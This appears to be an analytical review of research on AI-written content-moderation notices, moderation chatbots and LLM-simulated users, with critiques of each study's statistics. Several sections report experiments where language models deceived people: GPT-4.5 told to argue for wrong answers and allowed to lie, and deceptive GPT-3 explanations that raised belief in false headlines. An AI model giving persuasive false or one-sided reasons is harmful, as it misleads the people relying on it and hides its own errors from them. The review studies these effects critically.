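| | About the removed comment | About behaviour online in general |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | "Why do you think you wrote that?" | What makes an online conversation productive, or whether the user had ever behaved in ways they weren't proud of |
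| Invited users who agreed to take part | 20% (396 of 1,995) | 9% (497 of 5,398) |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The percentages for hostility and self-reflection exclude users who never answered the opening question. Some users reflected on their behavior without regret, cheerfully admitting they enjoyed being nasty. Others wrote at length about loneliness or about growing up in a home where they had to push back. A few changed their tone during the chat. One user first defended a comment by describing how disgusting the other person had been, then agreed with the bot and admitted saying something wrong.

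Twice as many users agreed to talk when the invitation asked about their removed comment as when it was general, but this did not lead to more reflection. If everyone who agreed had gone on to talk, 1,000 invitations about a removed comment would have produced about 58 hostile conversations and 24 reflective ones, while 1,000 general invitations would have produced about 10 hostile ones and 31 reflective ones. The general invitation looks better for a platform that wants people to think about their behaviour, even though fewer accept it.

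The comparison doesn't prove that mentioning the comment caused the hostility. The researchers changed the invitation, the opening question and the chatbot's instructions together, and they ran the two versions one after the other rather than randomly assigning people to them. The people who accept a vague invitation to chat about Reddit may also be calmer to begin with, since someone angry about a removal has an obvious reason to answer a message about it.

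The trade-off is awkward for anyone using dialogue to explain removals, because the removed post is the one thing an affected user is likely to want to discuss. A friendly chat about online manners would not help the woman from the bus. But the hostility may have come less from the topic than from how the chatbots raised it. They quoted the comment, called it toxic, and asked the user to account for it. Users might respond better to a moderator that waited for them to ask a question, but the experiment did not test this.

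The chatbots also saw only the removed comment, not the discussion around it, and users often complained that the bot lacked the context to see why a comment wasn't toxic. Some of those users may have been right. The study included only comments that had been removed and had a high Perspective score, which excluded many doubtful cases but not all. One of the ten examples that Foote and colleagues list is a joke by someone who had taught what were presumably their pets to leave when they heard a swear word. Perspective scored it at 0.91 out of 1. The joke may have broken a rule against swearing, but it insulted nobody, and the chatbots' instructions were based on the assumption that the user had done something wrong.

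None of the chatbots could restore a comment, so talking to them couldn't change the outcome. Foote and colleagues suggest that future systems might let people reverse a ban through a good-faith conversation. That would give users a reason to take part, but it could also reward insincerity. A skilled troll could fake remorse in three messages, while the woman from the bus would have to apologize for condemning a slur or keep insisting that she was right, which a model might mistake for bad faith.

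### Whether the conversations changed anything

Foote and colleagues compared the participants' public comments in the four weeks after the removal with those in the four weeks before. They measured how toxic the comments were on average, what share of them was toxic, and how much people posted. They also recorded whether moderators removed anything else and, for the general chats, whether Reddit suspended the account. No chatbot made a statistically significant difference on any of these measures compared with the control group.

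The study could still have missed a modest effect. In the part about removed comments, the researchers estimated from their model that about 70% of the control group had another comment removed within four weeks. The storytelling chatbot lowered this share by an estimated 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 6), and the plain explaining chatbot by an estimated 1.5 points (from a fall of 14 to a rise of 11). These results rule out a dramatic improvement, but the experiment was too small to detect a fall of 5 points, which would still be useful to a platform with millions of removals.

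The people who talked most thoughtfully may also have had the least to improve, since those whose earlier comments were more toxic were more likely to have a hostile conversation. Someone who loses their temper twice a year can sincerely regret it without any visible change in the following month. Still, neither reflective nor hostile conversations did much to predict how a person's behaviour would change. This gives some support to the sceptical observers in Cho and colleagues' study, because what people express to a moderator seems to be a poor sign of what they do next.

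The experiment did not measure whether the conversation made the removal seem more justified to participants, and the Twitter survey showed that later behaviour is a poor guide to perceived fairness. The null result is therefore evidence against using these chatbots to reform people, but not much evidence about using them to explain removals. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4. Current models would probably handle the conversation better, but they would still face the problem that 88% of the people invited did not take part.

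### Users played by a language model

Because experiments on real users are slow and can upset people, some researchers have language models play the users. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) describes a simulated social network with 30 such users. Each had a personality based on data about Reddit users, and an age, income, political leaning and other traits based on a large American survey. A model with its safety restrictions removed wrote all the users' posts and replies.

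The simulator runs each discussion twice, with and without moderation. In the moderated version, a user who writes something toxic receives a message, which the model reads before writing that user's next post. The message is either a standard warning or one that a model wrote for that user. The researchers tried three tones for the personalized messages: empathetic, authoritative, and what they call neutral, where the model could choose the tone for each case.

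The neutral messages worked best. They reduced the total toxicity of the discussion by 8 to 11% in four of the five runs and had no effect in the fifth. The other messages had less consistent effects, ranging from a 10% reduction to a 6% increase. Even the results for the neutral messages are shaky, because three of the four reductions were significant only at p < 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05.

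This seems more encouraging for moderators than the Reddit experiment, but a reduction of that size might not have been detectable among Foote and colleagues' participants. The simulated users also could not reply, so the study tested personalized notices rather than dialogue. The moderator knew each user's personality and background, information that real platforms often lack and that many users would not want them to use.

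More importantly, a model may not react to a warning as a person would. Real users can ignore a warning, resent it, or leave, but a simulated user always reads it, and developers train language models to act on the text they are given. Fidone and colleagues checked that their simulated users were realistically unpleasant. For example, less agreeable characters wrote more toxic posts, as less agreeable people do on Reddit. But the team did not check whether the characters responded realistically to moderation, which it lists as future work.

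Models can also rate moderators in place of people. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4 answer their survey questions, its scores correlated moderately with those of the role-playing participants (between 0.37 and 0.57, depending on the question). But it rated the two weakest moderators too highly and couldn't reliably rank moderators with similar ratings.

Simulated conversations are more useful for finding faults before any user is involved. Cho and colleagues refined their moderators' instructions by having the moderators argue with a model that played a rude user who would never change their mind. Foote and colleagues played difficult users themselves. The most common fault they found was that their chatbots sounded too much alike, which they fixed before launch. They discovered how condescending the chatbots seemed only when users whose comments had actually been removed began to reply.

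## Whether well-written reasons make wrong decisions seem fair

The platform removed the woman's post by mistake, but its polite, specific notice may have made the removal seem fairer to her than a form letter would have. That alone wouldn't be alarming, since a good explanation should make correct decisions seem fairer, and some of that effect may carry over to mistakes. The worrying claim is that a fluent, tailored explanation for removing a post raises perceived fairness about as much when the removal is wrong as when it is right. If so, a platform could improve its fairness ratings by writing better explanations, without making fewer mistakes.

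### An experiment with six notices

To test the claim, researchers would take correct and wrong removals and show each participant a notice with no reason, a template reason, or a tailored reason, which makes six combinations. The fairness ratings below, on a seven-point scale, are invented to show two ways the experiment could turn out.

| Invented result | Decision | No reason | Template | Tailored reason | Gain from the tailored reason |
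|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General lift | Correct | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | +1.1 |
| General lift | Wrong | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | +1.1 |
| Calibrated trust | Correct | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | +1.1 |
| Calibrated trust | Wrong | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | −0.2 |

If the claim is true, the results will look like the general lift. People still rate the wrong removal a full point lower whichever notice they see, so they do notice the mistake. But the tailored reason raises its rating to 3.6, just above that of a correct removal with no reason. With calibrated trust, the tailored reason slightly lowers the rating of the wrong removal, perhaps because it shows people what the moderator overlooked. The gain for the correct removal minus the gain for the wrong one distinguishes the two patterns. This difference is 0 for the general lift and 1.1 − (−0.2) = 1.3 for calibrated trust. A real result could easily fall in between.

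Measuring that number takes many people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and n people see each combination, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 1.5 × √(4 ÷ n). With 25 people per combination, that is 0.6, so the result would be uncertain by about 1.2 points in either direction. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.3 points would take about 385 people per combination.

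The answer also depends on what participants can see. The woman's friend, who has only the notice, cannot know that the rule allows quotation. A wrong removal looks the same to him as a correct one, so any rise in perceived fairness will apply to both. The experiment is only informative if participants also see the post and the rule. One way to run it would be to show everyone the same post, removal and notice, but give half of them a rule with an exception for quotation and the other half a rule without one.

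To study affected users, a platform could randomly assign the three kinds of notice to its ordinary removals, ask users how fair the decision was, and have an expert panel check afterwards which removals were correct. Wrongly removing posts on purpose would be unethical, so the study would rely on mistakes that happen anyway.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether well-written reasons make wrong moderation decisions seem fair. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) comes fairly close. It reports an online experiment on how explanations affect perceived fairness in different contexts and for different kinds of harmful content, but it does not compare correct removals with wrong ones. Other studies test parts of the question, mostly outside moderation.

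### Reasons with nothing in them

A notice might persuade users simply because it has the form of a reason. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports a famous experiment in which a researcher asked each of 120 people about to use a library photocopier for permission to go first. The researcher gave some people no reason, some a real one (being in a rush) and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

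When the researcher had 20 pages to copy, the empty reason was no better than none, and only the real one helped. That matters for moderation, because losing a post is closer to waiting for 20 pages than for five. The groups were also small, averaging about 20 people. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the experiment, including recent ones with no sign of doubt. Yet in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Valerie Folkes, people at copiers were less willing to help when the reason was poor, such as not wanting to wait, so they seem to have paid attention to what the reason was.

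In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for their mother using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones, and ten got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Empty and real explanations had the same median rating on six of the eight questions about trust and understanding. But for the most direct statement, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median on a five-point scale was 3 with no explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones.

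The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although participants knew that the mother disliked salad. Nobody without an explanation chose it, but four of the ten people given empty explanations and four of the ten given real ones did. This resembles the problem in moderation on a small scale, since some participants followed the recommendation despite knowing a reason not to. But the difference between four people and none could be chance (p is about 0.09). The "empty" explanation also had some content, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result.

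Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, measured perceived fairness directly in a much larger experiment. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. In the daycare case, a mother learned that her child had not got a place. Each letter came from either a person or a fully automated system, and gave one of four kinds of reason or none. One kind was empty, stating only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations. The table shows how much each kind of reason added to perceived fairness, on a seven-point scale, compared with giving no reason.

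| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| General rule, plus what would have led to a different result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| General rule, plus what caused the result in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |

For automated decisions, the empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of the best one. The form of a reason therefore had some effect, but people clearly noticed the content. When a human decided on the university application, however, the empty reason did about as well as the specific ones. The specific reasons also cut the advantage of human decisions from around half a point to about 0.2 points. No language model wrote these letters, and the participants were reading about strangers. Henning and Langenbach also didn't vary whether the decisions were correct, and readers couldn't check, so a false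 statement that the daycare centres were full would presumably have worked as well as a true one.

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when the evidence it showed for its answers made little sense to a human. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust*, likewise found that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust, and that a model's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. Both studies predate chatbots, and older systems often gave strange explanations that alerted users to possible mistakes. Users have lost that warning sign with language models, which can produce a sensible-sounding reason for almost any verdict.

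### Polish, length and detail

A model's tailored explanation usually differs from a template in at least three ways: it reads better, is longer, and refers to the post. Any of these could make a decision seem fairer, and the experiment with six notices can't separate their effects unless the template is as fluent and as long as the tailored reason. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models justify decisions about different groups of people, also distinguishes tone, certainty and sophistication of language. For example, an explanation can be long enough but still sound dismissive.

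Henning and Langenbach's specific letters stated the general rule and then added a sentence about the case. This made them longer as well as more detailed, so the effect of detail can't be separated from that of length. Length alone seems an unlikely cause, though, because Zhou and colleagues found more resistance after longer messages on Reddit.

An experiment on film recommendations separates the causes better. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, asked 759 Americans which popular films they had seen and then recommended others. One group got no explanation, another got a generic explanation of what was good about the film, and a third got one that linked the film to those they had already seen. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both kinds, which were similar in length and limited to 100 words each.

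On a combined score for trust, transparency and being able to give feedback, the generic explanations did no better than none (4.97 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale), while the tailored ones scored 5.38. The generic explanations also made people less willing to watch the film (4.36 against 4.61 without any explanation), while the tailored ones made them more willing (4.85). Fluent text therefore improved trust only when it referred to the reader. However, the generic texts tended to be jokey (one described *Interstellar* as "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness"), which may have reduced trust, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tailoring.

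One participant said she trusted an explanation because it mentioned films she had seen and described their characters accurately. Her reaction suggests how a tailored reason could mislead an affected user. She could confirm that the details were right, but they didn't show that she would like the new film. Likewise, the woman from the bus can confirm what her notice says about her post without learning whether she broke the rule.

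Feng and colleagues also noticed that the explanations treated having seen a film as evidence of liking it. Some viewers objected, as people do when a machine is wrong about something they know well. But a film recommendation harms nobody, and readers have no reason to resent it. When a post is removed, an explanation that cites details from it might feel like an accusation, as such details did to the Reddit users whom chatbots asked about their deleted comments.

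### Trust in wrong hate speech labels

The study closest to moderation is a master's thesis from Finland, Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*. Eight people judged a program's classifications of 100 posts, some of them hate speech, under four conditions:

- The label alone, from BERT, an older and smaller language model that doesn't write explanations.
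- An explanation written by a GPT model working on its own.
- An explanation by a GPT model that had received BERT's label.
- The same, but the GPT model also received scores for how much each word had contributed to BERT's label.

Participants rated each version from 1 to 5 on plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness, giving 9,600 ratings in total. All three kinds of GPT explanation scored higher than the bare label on every scale, by about half to two thirds of a standard deviation. Whether the classification was correct made much less difference, as trust in wrong classifications was 96 to 98% of trust in correct ones.

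If that also holds for the bare labels, the explanations must have raised trust about equally for right and wrong classifications, as in the general lift. Participants also couldn't tell which explanations were faithful. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (below 0.03) with Aziz's measure, which was based on the words human annotators had marked as the reason for a label. Adding the word scores made explanations seem slightly more faithful (by about 0.17 points) but didn't help participants recognize the faithful ones.

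The 9,600 ratings make the averages for these eight participants precise, but eight people are very few, so the ratings are weak evidence of how others would respond. Every participant also saw each post under all four conditions and could compare the bare label with full paragraphs about the same post, which probably made the label look worse than it would have on its own. None of the participants had had a post removed, so their task was closer to a reviewer's, though they had no reviewer training.

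The study measured trustworthiness rather than fairness. Somebody could trust how a classifier labeled a post and still find it unfair to remove the post without asking its author. People also often disagree about what counts as hate speech, so participants may have trusted some of the labels counted as wrong because they agreed with the program rather than the dataset.

### Right and wrong answers to exam problems

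Exam problems avoid that difficulty because they have agreed answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged an AI's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

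The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw a *one-sided explanation*, which a model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. A third saw a *two-sided explanation*, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. The last two saw the text the answering model produced while working on the problem, one in full and the other in summary.

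| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | not asked |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

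In a study by Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. People accepted slightly more mistakes but also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to calibrated trust than to a general rise in acceptance. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness".

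Part of the confusion comes from Palod and colleagues' main measure, *false trust*, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With the one-sided explanation, people accepted 66.0% of all answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. Since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 58% of the wrong ones (0.66 × 0.439 ÷ 0.5). With no explanation, they accepted fewer of the wrong answers (54%), but false trust was higher, at 47.3%. False trust can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if their acceptance of right answers rises by a larger proportion. Palod and colleagues write that explanations increased false trust compared with the bare answer, but by their own measure every kind of explanation reduced it.

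The experiment is also too small to settle the question. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments. The gains from a one-sided explanation for right and wrong answers differ by 9.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +29. The interval should probably be wider, because it treats each person's answers as independent. The data are therefore compatible with an equal gain for right and wrong answers, and also with a strong improvement in people's judgment.

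Only with the two-sided explanation did people accept noticeably fewer wrong answers than with the bare answer (47% against 54%), and they still accepted more right ones. The 7-point drop could again be chance (the interval runs from about −21 to +7). But an argument against the answer would plausibly help someone who can't come up with one. For the woman from the bus, a two-sided notice might say that her post spells out a slur, but that she seems to be quoting someone to condemn what they said, which the rule allows. She would then know what to appeal about, and the platform would have to explain why it removed the post anyway.

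Two-sided notices would also have drawbacks. People accepted fewer right answers with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one (68% versus 74%), so users might come to doubt correct removals. A model that has to argue against a correct decision may also have only weak arguments to offer. For one correct answer in the study, the case against it consisted mainly of mistakes someone could have made in reaching it. No one has yet tested how fair a removal seems when the platform admits there are arguments against it.

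People found the one-sided explanation the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the model's actual reasoning the least helpful. Users who saw a summary of the reasoning and found it helpful accepted 77% of the answers, while those who didn't find it helpful accepted 25%. Yet the two groups judged the answers about equally well (57% and 58% correct). People who feel they understand a decision seem more likely to accept it but no better at judging it, though they may also call an explanation helpful because they already agree with the answer. A platform that asks users whether its notices were helpful would have the same trouble interpreting the replies.

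### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned above a certain income. They saw a table of facts about the person, such as education and age, and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation, and the others got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one of about the same length.

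People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they didn't make better decisions. They relied more on the model whether it was right or wrong, and in some conditions the increase was larger when it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to ignore it, and the explanations seem to have made people worse at this. However, the comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't planned it in advance.

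Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because they were exaggerated, and people took longer to decide. Together with the film experiment, this suggests that polished wording is not the main risk. A plain, neutral reason, like the one in the notice about the slur, may be the most convincing.

The results differ from those for exam problems, where the one-sided explanation seemed to help people more when the answer was right than when it was wrong. This is possibly because a solution to a mathematics problem consists of steps, and a reader may notice when one doesn't follow. An explanation of why a student will probably fail only lists considerations, with no steps to check. Moderation notices can resemble either. A notice that quotes the whole rule, including its exceptions, gives the reader a step to check, but one that says a word "demeans everyone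 who shares your neighbour's background" does not.

Explanations may be especially persuasive when they recommend rejecting something. In an experiment described in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, evaluators screened ideas for innovations with advice from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to follow the advice, particularly advice to reject an idea, so they turned down substantially more ideas that an expert panel thought should have gone forward. A reviewer who upholds a wrongful removal makes the same kind of mistake. Similarly, *Plausibility Machines* (2026) found that readers tended to see bias in fairly neutral news articles after reading a language model's explanation of the bias. Explanations by humans were more cautious and more accurate.

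### Advisers that are always wrong

Users who can't judge a single explanation might still learn over time that a moderator is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with psychology students. The students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the adviser to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to lie.

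In the third of the four experiments, with 420 students, the adviser argued for the correct answer in either all or none of the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had got right and felt sure about. Only some students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The table shows how many of those who had a full conversation gave up their correct answer at the end.

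| Adviser's record in the first four discussions | Students who learned the correct answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, students who had just heard four wrong arguments in a row were not reliably harder to mislead than those who had heard four right ones (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, students reported that the consistently wrong adviser made more mistakes than the consistently right one, but they followed both equally often.

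Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it also made them more likely to follow the good one when it was wrong. Of the students who had seen the good adviser proved right four times, two thirds then gave up a correct answer on its advice. A moderation model is more like the good adviser, since it is right most of the time. Showing users its accuracy figures would probably make them trust it more, even in the rare cases where it is wrong.

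A separate group of students saw only a line stating which answer was correct. Of these students, 17% abandoned their correct answers, compared with 42% of those who had conversations. Arguments for a wrong answer can therefore persuade even people who started with the right one. But the conversations were also interactive and lasted up to five minutes, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, and a one-way notice might have less effect.

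People's own knowledge also helped. In the first discussion of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, students discussed questions they felt sure about. When the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure of, it persuaded them no more often when it was right. Likewise, the woman from the bus should be harder to fool than a bystander because she knows she was quoting the man, but she may be no harder to fool about the rule, which she has probably never read.

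### Whether a removed user ever finds out

Jones and colleagues doubt that people usually get the kind of feedback that helped their students, because in real life feedback often comes late, has several possible causes, or never comes. All of this applies to moderation. The students learned the correct answer within minutes, five times in a row, but a user whose post is removed is told only that she broke a rule, and nobody later tells her whether that decision was correct.

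She could look up the rule herself and find the exception, but a convincing notice gives her little reason to. She could also appeal, and if the decision were reversed, she would learn that it had been wrong. But if the appeal fails, she can't tell whether the removal was correct or the second decision repeated the first one's mistake. Users who accept the notice never appeal at all, so the more convincing a wrong explanation is, the less likely its reader is to discover that it was wrong.

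Even good feedback might not be enough. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every choice whether it had been correct, but the explanations still made them rely more on wrong predictions. Participants learned that the model was usually right, which didn't help them recognize when it was wrong. To recognize a wrong decision, the woman from the bus would need to know something about her own case, such as the sentence in the rule that the notice left out.

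Reviewers are better placed than users to learn when a well-written reason has made a wrong decision seem fair. They see many decisions, and a platform can mix in cases that an expert panel has already settled, then tell reviewers how they did. Bystanders are in the worst position because they may see only a handful of removals a year and never hear how any of them ended. Yet most of the fairness ratings in experiments so far have come from bystanders and people asked to imagine a removal.

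## How an explanation changes the reader's judgment of the post

A notice can change what people think of the post, as well as how fair the removal seems. The woman from the bus *accepts* the decision if she leaves the post down and moves on, and *believes* it if she comes to think that her post broke the rule. She could accept it without believing it, because she has to get to work and a short post isn't worth an argument. Or the notice might convince her that the rule covers any use of the slur, and she might still demand that the platform restore her post and change a rule that stops people from reporting racism.

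The difference between accepting a removal and believing the explanation for it matters most when the removal is wrong. A user can accept a wrong removal and still know that the platform made a mistake, unless they believe the explanation. If a reviewer believes it, they won't correct the mistake.

### Arguing both sides of the same tweets

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of how a model's explanations affect people's view of a post. It used 100 tweets from a research dataset, 50 that most annotators had labeled hateful and 50 that most had labeled normal. The researchers had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, write one argument that each tweet was hateful and another that it wasn't. Each argument had a short version and a longer, step-by-step version. GPT-3 also wrote a neutral description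 of each tweet's context.

The 2,400 participants, all in the United States, rated tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), using a definition of hate speech as an attack on people for attributes such as race or religion. Each of the 100 tweets appeared in eight versions, and three people rated each version. That makes 2,400 ratings, so each participant apparently rated one tweet once, rather than before and after reading an explanation. The table gives the average ratings and, in brackets, the change from the version without an explanation.

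| What people read with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short argument that it is hateful | 3.64 (+0.48) | 3.94 (−0.02) | 0.30 |
| Short argument that it isn't | 2.73 (−0.43) | 3.57 (−0.39) | 0.84 |
| Both short arguments | 3.14 (−0.02) | 3.97 (+0.01) | 0.83 |
| Step-by-step argument that it is hateful | 3.25 (+0.09) | 4.39 (+0.43) | 1.14 |
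| Step-by-step argument that it isn't | 2.69 (−0.47) | 3.81 (−0.15) | 1.12 |
| Both step-by-step arguments | 3.13 (−0.03) | 4.11 (+0.15) | 0.98 |
| Context only | 2.82 (−0.34) | 4.05 (+0.09) | 1.23 |

(For the context descriptions, the paper lists changes of −0.24 and +0.11, which don't match its own averages.)

A short argument that a tweet was hateful raised the hatefulness ratings of non-hateful tweets by about half a point but did not raise those of hateful tweets. This is worse than raising all the ratings, because the argument swayed people only when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that people had already recognized the hateful tweets as hateful. That can't be the whole reason, since step-by-step arguments raised the ratings of those same tweets from 3.96 to 4.39.

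The gap in the last column measures how well people told the two kinds of tweet apart. The short argument for hatefulness cut it from 0.80 to 0.30. The step-by-step arguments widened it by less than about 0.4, which could easily be chance if the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. This is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning helps people judge. The context descriptions produced the widest gap, although they mostly summarized the tweet and people rated them the least persuasive.

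When people saw both arguments side by side, their average ratings barely changed, so Wang and colleagues recommend this format for moderators. It kept a one-sided argument from swaying people, but those who read the short pair of arguments were no better at telling hateful tweets from the rest than people who had read neither.

Participants also rated the explanations, and even those they rated poorly could affect their judgment of a tweet. The short arguments that a hateful tweet was harmless scored only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet the tweets' hatefulness ratings fell by 0.39. Participants rated the short arguments for hatefulness almost as persuasive when they were wrong (3.37) as when they were right (3.60). In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators gave lower marks for content to explanations that justified a wrong classification, even when the text was fluent. However, these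 annotators had helped build the test set, so they were unusually well prepared to spot a bad reason.

### Whether a fifth of the labels really changed

The study's best-known figure is that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets. To get it, Wang and colleagues counted ratings of 1 and 2 as "non-hateful" and 4 and 5 as "hateful", and gave each tweet the label that most of its three raters chose. They then counted the tweets that received a different label with an explanation than without one.

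One tweet began "maybe ban the nazis before u wanna worry about me". Without an explanation, three people rated it 2, 2 and 4, so it was labeled non-hateful. Three other people read GPT-3's argument that the tweet played down Nazi ideology and rated it 4, 1 and 4, so it was labeled hateful. The argument may have persuaded someone, but one person in the first group rated the tweet 4 without seeing it, and the second group may simply have had two such people. The second group gave the argument only 2 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

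It is possible to estimate how often this would happen by chance. If a share *p* of all people would call a tweet hateful, a panel of three will do so with probability

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

and two separate panels will disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). For a tweet that 80% of people find hateful, q is 0.896 and the panels disagree 19% of the time.

The tweets in this study were more divisive than most, because Wang and colleagues chose them so that the dataset's original annotators had split two to one on half of them and agreed on the rest. Suppose that two thirds of people share the majority view of each disputed tweet, and 95% share it for the others. Two panels would then disagree on about 38% of the disputed tweets and 1% of the others, or about 20% overall, even if nobody read an explanation. This is a rough estimate because it leaves out middle ratings of 3.

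The results for two-sided explanations also suggest that chance caused many of the changes. Wang and colleagues found many changed labels with the short pairs of arguments, even though the average ratings stayed the same. The step-by-step pairs changed fewer labels, so chance alone may not account for a full 20%. The study had no second panel rating the tweets without explanations, which would have shown how many labels change by chance. The averages are better evidence of persuasion, because random disagreement would raise ratings about as often as it lowered them.

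"Misclassify" is also too strong, since a label that differs from an earlier panel's isn't necessarily wrong. Even without an explanation, people rated the "non-hateful" tweets slightly above the middle of the scale. The dataset's labels are uncertain too. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the dataset, reports agreement between annotators of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 posts whose labels contradicted a new model's output and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Those 335 make up 17% of the whole test sample, though the researchers reviewed only posts that counted against the model.

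### Explanations of true and false headlines

News headlines avoid some of this uncertainty. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, they received feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. Some saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and others also saw GPT-3's explanation for the label. About half of the feedback was deceptive. The preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (2024), has 1,192 participants because it includes people who judged trivia instead of headlines.

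A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so it accounted for only about 30% of the total effect. If moderation works the same way, a bystander who sees that a platform has removed a post may think worse of the post before reading any reasons.

The researchers also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings more after reading them (by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones). The limits of the rating scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

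Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less when a deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid (by 0.35 points). They found no reliable difference for true headlines. They call an explanation *logically valid* if the label would have to be true whenever the explanation is. For example, GPT-3 defended a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand. It wrote that the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. This explanation is invalid because both statements could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

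The woman's notice would probably pass this test. If the rule bars all language that demeans people for their ethnic origin, and the slur does so, then her post breaks the rule. The reasoning is valid, but it leaves out the rule's exception. Showing her that exception would help her more than teaching her to spot bad logic, which Danry and colleagues recommend.

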